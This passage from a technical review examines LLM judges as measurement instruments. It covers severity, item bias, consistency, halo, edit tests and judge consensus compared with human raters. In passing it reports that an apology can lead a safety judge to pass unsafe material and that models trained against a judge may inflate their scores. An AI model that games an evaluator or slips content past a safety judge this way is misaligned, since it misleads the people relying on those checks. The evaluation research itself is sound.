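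Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions. They rated 5,990 comments with at least four human ratings each, and a set of 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. Sachdeva and Boudol then built one scale from the models' answers alone and compared it with the human scale.

The human and LLM scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, and spaced the questions about respect, attack and insult similarly. But at the hateful end, the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale, so the models needed stronger evidence before answering "yes" to the severe ones. The models also applied the general label "hate speech" at a lower point on the scale than people did.

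For example, one commenter swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. Of the people who rated the comment, 65% called it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models. Another commenter described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called that comment violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models said it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the questions about severe content more literally than people do, but apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group, perhaps because of safety training.

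The models also had trouble with the answer categories. The table gives results for five of the questions, with agreement figures from the 70 comments. The weighted kappa is the average of each model's agreement with the median human answer.

| Question about the comment | People with one another (alpha) | Models with one another (alpha) | Models with the median person (weighted kappa) | Models' thresholds in order? |
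|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it respectful? | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Is it insulting? | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 | One step out of order |
| Does it dehumanize? | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 | No |
| Does it call for violence? | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 | No |
| Does it call for mass killing? | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 | No |

When the models rated whether a comment calls for violence, "agree" and "strongly agree" did not work as successive steps on the scale, even though the agreement figures suggest the models are excellent judges of this. This could happen if they nearly always chose one end of the scale or the other. They would then agree closely with one another, but the middle categories would carry little information.

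The models are not unusual in this, since the human version of the scale already merges the five answers to each of these three questions into two, which made it work better. The disorder may have more to do with the questions than with the models, because it is hard to say what it would mean to agree, but not strongly, that a comment calls for mass killing.

When Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on the human scale, all of them had a lower severity than the median person. Severity means reluctance to give high ratings for hatefulness, so the models flagged comments more readily than the median person did. Severity ranged from −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.18 for GPT-5.4. This difference of 1.09 means that Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's ($e^{1.09} \approx 3.0$). Across a larger set of 33 models, severity correlated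 at 0.52 with a general index of capability, so more capable models tended to flag comments less readily.

These results come from one corpus, mostly in English, with one answer per model for each comment. The judges rated text written by people, not chatbot answers. Still, the results show that judges can reproduce a human ranking almost perfectly while using the scale differently.

### A judge whose severity depends on the item

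A single severity for each judge can hide the problem in the chatbot example, where the judge is harsher on emotional support than on advice. The test for this is differential rater functioning. It adds a term to the Rasch model for each combination of rater $j$ and kind of item $m$:

$$\log \frac{P_{nijkm}}{P_{nij(k-1)m}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - s_j - \tau_k - \beta_{jm}$$

If every $\beta_{jm}$ is close to zero, a single severity describes the judge on all kinds of item. In the chatbot example, $\beta_{jm}$ would be 1.2 higher for emotional support than for advice. The test needs human ratings of both kinds of item. Without them, nobody can tell whether the judge is harsher on emotional support or the emotional support answers are worse.

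Sachdeva and Boudol applied the test to the group that each comment targeted. Of the 126 terms (14 groups for each of nine models), 82 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 13 at most. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than people did, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than people did. The more capable models generally flagged comments about Black people less readily than expected, while the less capable ones generally flagged them more readily.

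A company that used one of these models to compare abuse against different groups would therefore get distorted results, even though the model ranks comments well overall. The test shows that the models differ from people, but not which of them is right, since human raters may also be more sensitive to abuse of some groups than others. Comments about different groups may also contain different kinds of abuse. If comments about one group call for violence more often, a model that interprets the question about violence literally could appear biased about that group.

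The same method can test whether irrelevant features of the prompt change a judge's severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first, most models became less likely to flag comments. The change was significant for the four least capable of the nine models, whose odds of giving the more hateful answer fell by 24% to 46%. Asking each question in a separate prompt made little difference to most models, but MiniMax M2.5's severity moved from −0.40 to −1.03.

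Smaller studies often have too little data to settle this question. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested whether its judge treated work produced with different chatbots equally. The gap between the judge's scores and those of three human raters was 0.33 points for GPT models and 0.15 for Claude models. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that is only weak evidence that the judge treated both alike. If the difference is real, it could reverse the ranking of two closely matched systems.

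*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that when a model correctly inferred a student's first language from an essay, its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers of English than for native ones. This may reflect the difficulty of the essays rather than prejudice, because essays that reveal a writer's first language may also have the most unusual grammar, which could make them harder to score.

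### How far apart are judges in severity?

Severity matters most in grading, where a few points can decide whether a student passes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and had each of 12 models score every essay three times. The human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, came from websites that correct practice essays.

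| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | −40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 |

All 12 correlations with people's scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores spanned 219 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, yet they would have given a student scores 149 points apart.

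Trained people differ much less than LLM judges in how severely they score. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33%. This comparison favors people, because a group of 11 models will naturally have a wider range than a pair of raters. After allowing for this, Sunkavalli found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the people.

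An LLM judge's severity also changes with the model version and the prompt. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average ENEM score by 133 points, so if a school had made that update halfway through the year, its students would have appeared to get much worse. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, making some models harsher and others more lenient.

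Severity may also vary with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this pattern comes from sorting the essays by those same human scores. An essay can land in the weakest fifth because its human grader was unusually harsh, and any other grader would then seem generous. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays by sorting them by one trained rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scores on two of the four sets, but not on a third, and they spread them out on the fourth. Where scores are compressed, adding a constant to each one can't correct both ends of the scale.

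Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores reduces its error. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average offset from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160, and estimating the offset from only 10 essays reduced it to 167. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite had wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human scores. The correction lowered this to 10%, but Nova Lite then wrongly passed 16%. The remaining error comes from disagreement about which essays are better, which adjusting for severity cannot remove.

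No standard correction works for every task. Nearly all the models tested on ENEM essays scored them more harshly than people did, while GPT-4o scored drawings more generously. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the LLM was the most lenient scorer, an older kind of machine-learning model was the strictest, and people were in between.

### Checking consistency before comparing with people

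There is little point in estimating a judge's severity if its scores change when somebody adds a typo to the prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a two-phase test that checks consistency first, without human labels.

They give the judge the original prompt and three trivial variations, with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They treat each version $p$ like a question in an exam and estimate the quality $\theta_j$ of each text $j$ from the scores on all four:

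$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})}}$$

This is the graded response model. The threshold $b_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring at least $k$. The discrimination $a_p$ measures how sharply the scores separate better texts from worse ones. Unlike the Rasch model, this model lets discrimination vary between versions of the prompt.

A judge has to meet two conditions to pass the first phase:

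- **Prompt consistency:** for each version of the prompt, the researchers measure how much estimated quality varies among texts with the same score. They then divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean, and the answer must be no more than 0.10. If the four results are 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.47, the ratio is 0.20 and the judge fails.
- **Marginal reliability:** at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates must reflect differences between texts, with the rest due to uncertainty in the estimates.

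Choi and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images, and none passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on 6 of the 14 text criteria, including the relevance of summaries and the helpfulness of answers, and on none of the 6 image criteria. Every model had low reliability (0.34 to 0.53) when judging whether a conversation was understandable. That question had only two possible answers, and if almost every conversation is understandable, we can learn little about quality from the answers.

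The two conditions have different remedies. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of conversations, more detailed instructions cut its inconsistency from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason before answering cut the inconsistency to 0.01. Replacing the three-point scale with a five-point one raised reliability from 0.57 to 0.95. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The limit of 0.10 is a convention in fields such as analytical chemistry, and a standard deviation from only four prompts is imprecise, so a judge that narrowly fails isn't necessarily worse than one that narrowly passes. Passing also doesn't show that a judge is right. Im's customer-service judge gave almost the same verdicts every time but missed most of the failures.

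The second phase compares the judge with people. Choi and colleagues estimate quality twice, once from the human ratings and once from the judge's, then compare the gap between the top-scoring and bottom-scoring texts. For nearly every text criterion, the gap was wider for the judges. They also plot the judge's quality estimates against the human scores. For the coherence of summaries, all seven judges' estimates rose steadily with the human scores. The researchers call this a calibration mismatch, meaning the judge seems to measure the same quality on a different scale, so rescaling its scores may help. On one image-editing task, the estimates flattened or fell as human scores rose. They call this a validity gap, and no rescaling that preserves the judge's order could fix it.

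The plots are more informative than the phase's summary measure, which is the distance between the two distributions of estimated quality. That distance ignores which text received which estimate, so a judge that gave the best texts the lowest scores and the worst texts the highest could still have a distance of zero. The measure is also poor at detecting overall leniency. The model centres the quality estimates near zero for both people and judges, so a judge that adds a point to every score will mostly get lower thresholds, which the second phase doesn't compare. The judges of the Mozambican stories might therefore have done well on this measure despite scoring 40 points too high. Comparing average scores on the same texts directly is simpler and would detect the leniency.

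### Are a few models a population of raters?

Tests of invariance compare groups of raters, and it isn't obvious what the group of LLM judges is. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population, with each answer coming from a different member. Their data fit the first view better, because without instructions to play different characters, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

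Running one judge many times is therefore more like asking one person repeatedly than like recruiting a panel. In Rondini and colleagues' study, GPT-4o seems to have supplied about half of all the ratings, but these show only how one model rates drawings. Prompting the model to play different characters would add variety, but of the researcher's choosing.

Using several models helps only if they represent the judges you care about. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats raters as a sample from a larger pool and predicts how reliable a new set of raters would be. With two tasks and two raters, it estimates reliability at 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI raters. The AI raters varied less in severity than the people did but disagreed more about individual writers.

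Sunkavalli found the opposite about severity, with models varying far more than people. Both results can be right, because each depends on which models the researchers included. Human raters come from a fairly clear larger pool, the other people an exam board could have trained, but there is no comparable pool of models. Two versions from one developer may be almost interchangeable or may differ by 133 points.

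It is therefore safer to treat each judge as a separate instrument and measure the severity of the exact model, version and prompt that you plan to use. The sample size that matters is then the number of rated texts, not the number of models. Suppose you know the quality of each text and the judge passes about half of them. Each verdict carries $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ units of information about severity, so with $n$ texts the standard error is

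$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.25n}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

You need about 180 texts to estimate the severity to within 0.3 either way with 95% confidence, which requires a standard error of about 0.15. You need about 360 texts in each of two domains to estimate the difference in severity between them equally well, because both estimates contribute error.

Scales with more categories provide more information per text. So do additional criteria, but they add less if the judge's ratings on different criteria all reflect the same general impression of the text (a halo effect). Nobody knows the true quality of each text, so researchers have to estimate it from human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol could estimate severity from only 70 comments because each had ten questions and more than 200 human ratings. With two or three ratings per text, errors in the human scores would add to the uncertainty, and a study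 would need more texts to find the same difference between domains.

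## Does the judge measure the intended quality or something that accompanies it?

Correcting a judge's severity helps only if its scores measure the intended quality. A judge scoring replies for warmth might respond mainly to exclamation marks. As long as warm replies contain more of them, its scores will agree with people's. The scores can also be perfectly repeatable, and therefore reliable, without being a valid measure of warmth.

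Real judges can be both consistent and biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers, presenting each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, nearly always repeated its verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But the share of its verdicts that went to one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with labels recording which answer was objectively correct was only 0.29 on one benchmark.

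Averaging several runs doesn't help, because it removes random error but not the errors the judge makes every time. In Sunkavalli's essay study, nine of the 12 judges reached a reproducibility of 0.80 with a single run. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's error was at least as large as the typical gap between two trained raters.

Some reliability figures depend much more on the answers being judged than on the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists, and calculated how consistently the ten points ranked the answers. This coefficient was 0.52 both for the judge's verdicts, about 5% of which were wrong, and for the error-free labels. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only the set of answers moved it from 0.01 to 0.68.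 Zhu objects similarly to the reliability threshold in Choi and colleagues' two-phase test, because that figure also depends on how much the texts differ in quality.

### Four kinds of evidence

Validity comes in degrees, and no single number establishes it. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it asks | Example for a judge of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the instructions cover all the important parts of the quality? | The rubric includes acknowledging feelings as well as friendly wording |
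| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same quality? | The scores rise and fall with people's warmth ratings |
| Discriminant | Do the scores stay apart from measures of other qualities? | A cold reply doesn't gain points for good grammar |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict what the quality should affect? | People who get high-scoring replies later report feeling supported |

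Most validation of LLM judges tests only their agreement with human ratings, which is convergent evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges: that they can stand in for human raters, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap.

The assumption that LLM judges can stand in for people also depends on the human ratings being valid. In SummEval, a popular set of rated summaries, raters scored fluency, meaning whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Three later papers tested LLM judges on these ratings. One used its own definition of fluency, one gave none, and one used the original but called the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. The papers also used different scales. A correlation with the SummEval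 ratings is therefore weak evidence that judges and people were rating the same thing.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite findings that LLM judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, a failure of discriminant validity. They also warn that a judge's explanations can sound plausible even when the verdict is wrong.

Using judges at scale can weaken predictive validity. If developers train a model on a judge's feedback and then evaluate it with a related judge, the model's scores may rise without it becoming more useful. Safety judges can also rely on superficial signs. In one cited study, adding an apology could make a judge classify unsafe material as harmless. The effects of using judges on crowd workers and the environment also matter, but they have little to do with what a score measures.

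Chehbouni and colleagues collected these failures from other papers, and many involve older models. The failures show how a judge can be invalid, but not how often current judges are invalid.

Researchers can check a judge's rubric before running the judge. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tests a rubric's content by comparing its weight for each topic with an expert panel's. It also checks whether the rubric's criteria score better than plausible substitutes, such as generic statements about quality or criteria from a neighbouring field.

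### The edit test

A more direct approach is to change the quality and see whether the verdict changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality unchanged and to alter its verdict when a small edit changes the quality.

Researchers tested whether LLM judges notice scientific claims that go beyond the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "The drug may lower blood pressure in men over 60". Reordering the phrases leaves the claim unchanged, but deleting "may" or replacing "men over 60" with "adults" produces a claim that goes beyond the evidence.

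Three people compared the original and edited sentences without being told which was which. The researchers kept 246 edits that a majority thought made the claim too strong, and 96 that a majority thought left it unchanged. Seven LLM judges then graded the sentences. The researchers converted each judge's grades into verdicts, using a cut-off at which the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the 96 harmless edits.

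| Judge | Kept its verdict after a harmless edit | Changed its verdict after a meaningful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 56% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 91% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 98% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98% | 9% |

On average, the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after harmless edits but changed only 31.9% after meaningful ones. Both figures are needed because a judge could get a perfect score on the first by approving every sentence, or on the second by changing its verdict after every edit.

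The judges changed their verdicts almost six times as often after meaningful edits as after harmless ones, so they responded to the intended quality to some extent. They were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more certain. They changed their verdict on 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but on only 21% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may".

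These figures probably exaggerate how much the judges miss. A judge can lower its grade without crossing the cut-off, and this counts as no change. The people also saw both sentences together, which makes a small difference easier to spot than when grading one sentence at a time. Without a human score on the judges' task, we can't tell how far 31.9% falls short of what a careful reader would achieve. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so leading models may do better.

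*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) had already reported a similar test, although Chen and colleagues believed that nobody had measured the response to meaningful edits before. For that test, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues inserted errors into chatbot answers and also made harmless changes, such as paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, left the score unchanged for 54% of the answers with factual errors and 71% of those with harmless changes.

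Giving GPT-4 Turbo a rubric raised these figures to 73% and 96%. The judge handled harmless changes better but missed more errors, so a test with only harmless changes would make the rubric look like an improvement. The rubric came with a three-point scale, which leaves little room for small deductions, but a five-point scale helped only slightly.

### How much agreement can surface form produce?

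Chen and colleagues also tested the labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple models to predict which of two answers a dataset marks as better. One used only length, another used counts of things such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and a third used short sequences of characters.

The best of these models reproduced 67% of the human votes on MT-Bench, 62% of the labels in each of two versions of RewardBench, and 55% of the labels in RM-Bench. Random guessing would get 50%. The 55% to 67% range covers only four of the five datasets examined, though it is often linked to all five. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual answers, so it has no pairs to predict. The term "surface form" is also slightly inaccurate, because sequences of three to five characters can capture short words and parts of longer ones.

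Some of these patterns come from how the datasets were built. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from succeeding by favoring long answers, but it overcorrected, so picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench deliberately includes each answer in several styles, which probably explains why its labels are the hardest to predict from surface form.

An agreement figure therefore needs a better baseline than chance. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that they matched 79% to 85% of the human votes, excluding ties. A surface model at 67% is about halfway between guessing and a judge at 85%. High agreement on such data can't show whether a judge recognises quality or relies partly on features that usually accompany it, such as length and formatting. The judge may not have used those features, and the human votes may still be right, since better answers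 may really have them.

Agreement with people is more informative than the overall figure when it is measured only on pairs where a cue, such as length, favors the answer people rejected. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 67 of 100 pairs. One judge agrees with them on all 67 but on only 18 of the other 33. Another agrees on 57 of the 67 and 28 of the 33. Both have 85% agreement overall, but the first is barely better than a coin flip on the pairs where people prefer the shorter answer.

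### When one impression colors every criterion

A judge's overall impression of a reply can skew its scores for specific qualities, as a surface cue can. For example, a judge that rates a reply highly overall because it is accurate may also give it high scores for warmth and clarity. Psychologists documented this halo effect in human raters more than a century ago. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly asks its judges about one criterion at a time to avoid the effect.

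Ordinary agreement figures can miss halo, which is a problem for discriminant validity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) gives an example from language learners' writing. One human rater's overall scores correlated more strongly with the reference scores for logicality (0.76) than the same rater's logicality scores did (0.72). Some LLM scores showed a similar pattern. A judge can therefore match people on every criterion without distinguishing between them.

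Good writers tend to be good at several things, so correlated scores don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to account for each essay's quality and each rater's severity, then measured the correlation that remained between a rater's scores on different criteria. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

When Sunkavalli had LLM judges score the same English essays as trained raters, using the same criteria, the judges showed less halo than the raters. An earlier comparison had suggested the opposite, with an average halo of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the raters. That gap narrowly exceeded the plan's threshold of 0.10, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the raters English ones, on different criteria.

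| English essays | Judges: median | Judges: range | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The fairer comparison gives no good evidence that LLM judges have more halo than trained people, but it doesn't establish that they have less. The same human raters had values of only 0.00 to 0.26 when the Rasch model included no LLM judges. Their values may be higher in the joint analysis because its estimate of each essay's quality depends more on the 11 LLM judges than on the two people. A person who likes an essay more than the judges do will then give scores above the model's predictions on every criterion, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second comparison was not part of the original plan.

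Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt is an easy change, and it lowered the median halo of six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16. But extra noise would also lower the correlation between criteria, so the result would be more convincing if the separate scores matched people's ratings of each criterion better.

Evidence that supports a judge may not carry over to its next version. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same developers. In every pair, the two models differed in severity by more than chance would explain, and the gaps ranged from 19 to 133 points.

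Agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity could shift while agreement stayed the same. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the harsher scores lowered weighted kappa from 0.36 to 0.25, but the correlation with human scores barely changed. Rescoring 20 essays with both versions would usually detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

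### When length stops tracking completeness

If a judge's agreement with people comes from a surface cue, it should fall in a domain where the cue and the quality come apart. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the cue points to the answer people prefer. If the judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of those pairs and a share $b$ of the rest, its overall agreement is

$$A = pa + (1 - p)b$$

The table applies this to the two judges that both reached 85%, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each domain.

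| Longer answer is better in | Judge that leans on length | Judge that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 67% of pairs | 85% | 85% |
| 50% of pairs | 77% | 85% |
| 20% of pairs | 64% | 85% |

The value of length as a cue changes between domains. In Züfle and colleagues' study, the longer of two conversations between strangers was usually the more successful one, but the shorter of two calls about flights was usually better. A judge that simply favored length would do better than chance on the conversations between strangers and worse than chance on the flight calls.

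Completeness shows how a cue can stop tracking the quality it usually accompanies. Zhu built answers from up to ten required points and replaced 65% of the missing points with a sentence on the same topic that didn't make the point. The number of sentences correlated at 0.63 with the number of points covered, so a judge that only counted sentences would seem moderately good at judging completeness. The correlation would be 1 without any filler, if each point takes one sentence. If filler replaced every missing point, all the answers would be equally long and counting sentences would be useless.

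Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better than counting, with a correlation of 0.92, but nearly all its errors raised the score. It credited 10.4% of the missing points and denied credit for only 0.1% of those present. At these rates, an answer that covers nine of ten points would score 9.1 on average, and one that covers two would score 2.8. The judge would therefore inflate scores more in a domain where answers leave more out.

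Current judges may not have a general preference for length. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low if people's votes partly follow length, since the judges matched most of those votes. But the surface models also used formatting and character patterns, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Norman and colleagues used only one prompt and caution against assuming the result holds for other rubrics or tasks.

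It is therefore worth testing for the cue in the new domain, for example by replacing a required point in a complete answer with filler of the same length and checking whether the judge lowers its score. The edit determines which version is more complete, so the test needs few human ratings. People should still check some of the edits, because apparently harmless additions can change the meaning. In their edit test, Chen and colleagues had to drop both kinds of edit that added length, because their annotators couldn't agree on whether the claims had stayed the same.

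## If several LLM judges agree, will people agree with them?

Judge consensus, the agreement among several LLM judges, is the easiest predictor to measure because you only need to run the judges on the same texts and compare their scores. If high consensus meant that people would agree with the judges too, you could decide where to use them without collecting human labels. A 2024 study suggests that consensus is a good guide, but a 2026 study suggests that relying on it is risky.

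### A rule from software engineering

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, had six language models repeat ten rating tasks from five datasets that people had already rated. Raters decided, for example, whether a summary described code accurately, or whether a code change had dealt with a warning from an automatic checker. The table gives average alphas for seven of the tasks, using the three strongest models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

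| Task | Models with one another | Models with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Is the code summary accurate? | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Is the code summary concise? | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Are two code summaries similar? | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Does a requirement state a cause? | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
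| Did a change deal with the warning? | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Across all ten tasks, the models' agreement with one another had a rank correlation of 0.65 with their agreement with people. The researchers therefore propose labeling three or four examples, giving them to several strong models and having the models do the whole task. If the models' agreement with one another, measured by alpha, is above 0.5, the researchers consider it safe for a model to replace one human rating of each item. Otherwise, a model should replace a rating only on items where its confidence is high. In either case, the researchers advise against replacing all the human raters.

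Low agreement among the models (an alpha of 0.12) correctly predicted that a judge would not do well on the task about warnings. People agreed closely on that task, so human agreement alone would have suggested that a judge would do well.

High agreement among the models was less informative. On eight of the ten tasks, it passes the cut-off of 0.5, but the models' alphas with people range from 0.21 to 0.77. Across those eight tasks, the rank correlation between the models' agreement with each other and their agreement with people is only about 0.4. The similarity task passes with 0.68, yet in the researchers' own test, GPT-4 could replace only half of one rater's work on it before agreement changed significantly. The ten tasks are also not independent, since four use the same code summaries and three use the same pairs of functions.

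### The same consensus with different causes

Suppose two panels of judges score replies for warmth. In the first panel, 60% of the variance in each judge's scores comes from warmth as people see it, and 40% is noise specific to that judge. In the second, 20% comes from warmth, 40% from the judges' shared bias toward polite phrases, and 40% from noise specific to each judge. In both panels, any two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.60. But a judge's correlation with warmth is $\sqrt{0.60} \approx 0.77$ in the first panel and $\sqrt{0.20} \approx 0.45$ in the second. You can't use the correlations among the judges to tell which panel you have.

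Mukherjee and colleagues found signs of this problem in Indian languages. Their study covers 42 judges (15 models and 27 trained or specially prompted versions), two benchmarks and eight languages. The main comparison uses the 1,182 answers described earlier and five of the judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4. Correlations in the table are between pairs of raters, except in the last column.

| Criterion | Judges with one another | People with one another | Judges with people | Corrected for noise |
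|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another. If both groups had been responding to the same quality with the same amount of noise, the correlation between a judge and a person would also have been about 0.36, but it was only 0.207. On task quality, which a rater can check, the judges' ratings came much closer to people's.

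The last column applies the correction for attenuation, with the judges' agreement with one another as their reliability. For linguistic acceptability, it gives

$$\frac{0.207}{\sqrt{0.356 \times 0.357}} \approx 0.58$$

The 0.58 is higher than the 0.35 given earlier for the same criterion because the earlier figure treated each judge's scores as free of noise. It estimates the correlation between the average scores of a very large panel of such judges and those of a very large panel of such people. The two averages would share only about a third of their variance (0.58 squared), compared with about 70% for task quality.

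These estimates come from five judges, three raters per answer and one checkable criterion. The gap also varied by language. In Bengali, the judges' average correlation with one another was 0.227 higher than their correlation with people, but in Telugu it was only 0.005 higher.

The judges appear to do worse on the other benchmark, which consists of medical answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Their average correlation was 0.180 with each other and 0.093 with people. When the models without extra training or special prompts chose between two answers, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. However, the dataset pools the ratings of 15 people without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how much those people agreed. Noisy human ratings may explain much of the gap.

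### Why more judges don't close the gap

Mukherjee and colleagues explain their results geometrically, using a space with one dimension for each answer. Each rater's scores, minus that rater's average, form an arrow in this space, and the Pearson correlation between two raters is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 1 corresponds to an angle of 0°, a correlation of 0 to 90°, and the 0.207 for linguistic acceptability to 78°.

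Averaging several judges cancels much of what is specific to each one, so the panel's arrow turns towards the judges' shared direction. If people share a different direction, adding more judges can't remove the angle between the two directions. That angle is about 34° for task quality and 55° for linguistic acceptability, based on the corrected correlations above.

The next table shows the effect of adding judges. Each figure is a correlation with the average of two people's ratings, converted from the angles the researchers report. The last column gives a third person's correlation with the same average.

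| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Two judges were enough to beat one person on task quality, but five were not enough on the other criteria. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited panel of these judges would fall short of one person there. That estimate is probably too low, because they assume that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor. The usual formula for averaging raters fits their results for one to five judges fairly well and gives higher limits of 0.42 for linguistic acceptability, which is almost the level of one person, and 0.49 for hallucinations, which is somewhat above it. This suggests that even an unlimited panel of similar LLM judges is worth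 roughly one person on these two criteria, while an unlimited panel of people would reach about 0.73.

Training three open models on human ratings of other medical answers didn't fix the problem either. Before training, the models' scores varied about a third as much as people's. Afterward they varied about as much, but their average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Training mostly exaggerated differences already in the models' scores or changed the scores in ways unrelated to the human ratings. By the researchers' measure, at most 3.5% of the change was in the direction of people's scores.

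Showing the judges examples that people had rated helped more, but the best correlation was still weak, at 0.184. It came from a trained version of Sarvam-M, an Indian model, with three such examples in its prompt. An untrained version with examples did practically as well overall, though it didn't improve on completeness. Both beat GPT-5.5, which reached 0.123 without examples.

### Can the pattern of human disagreement warn you?

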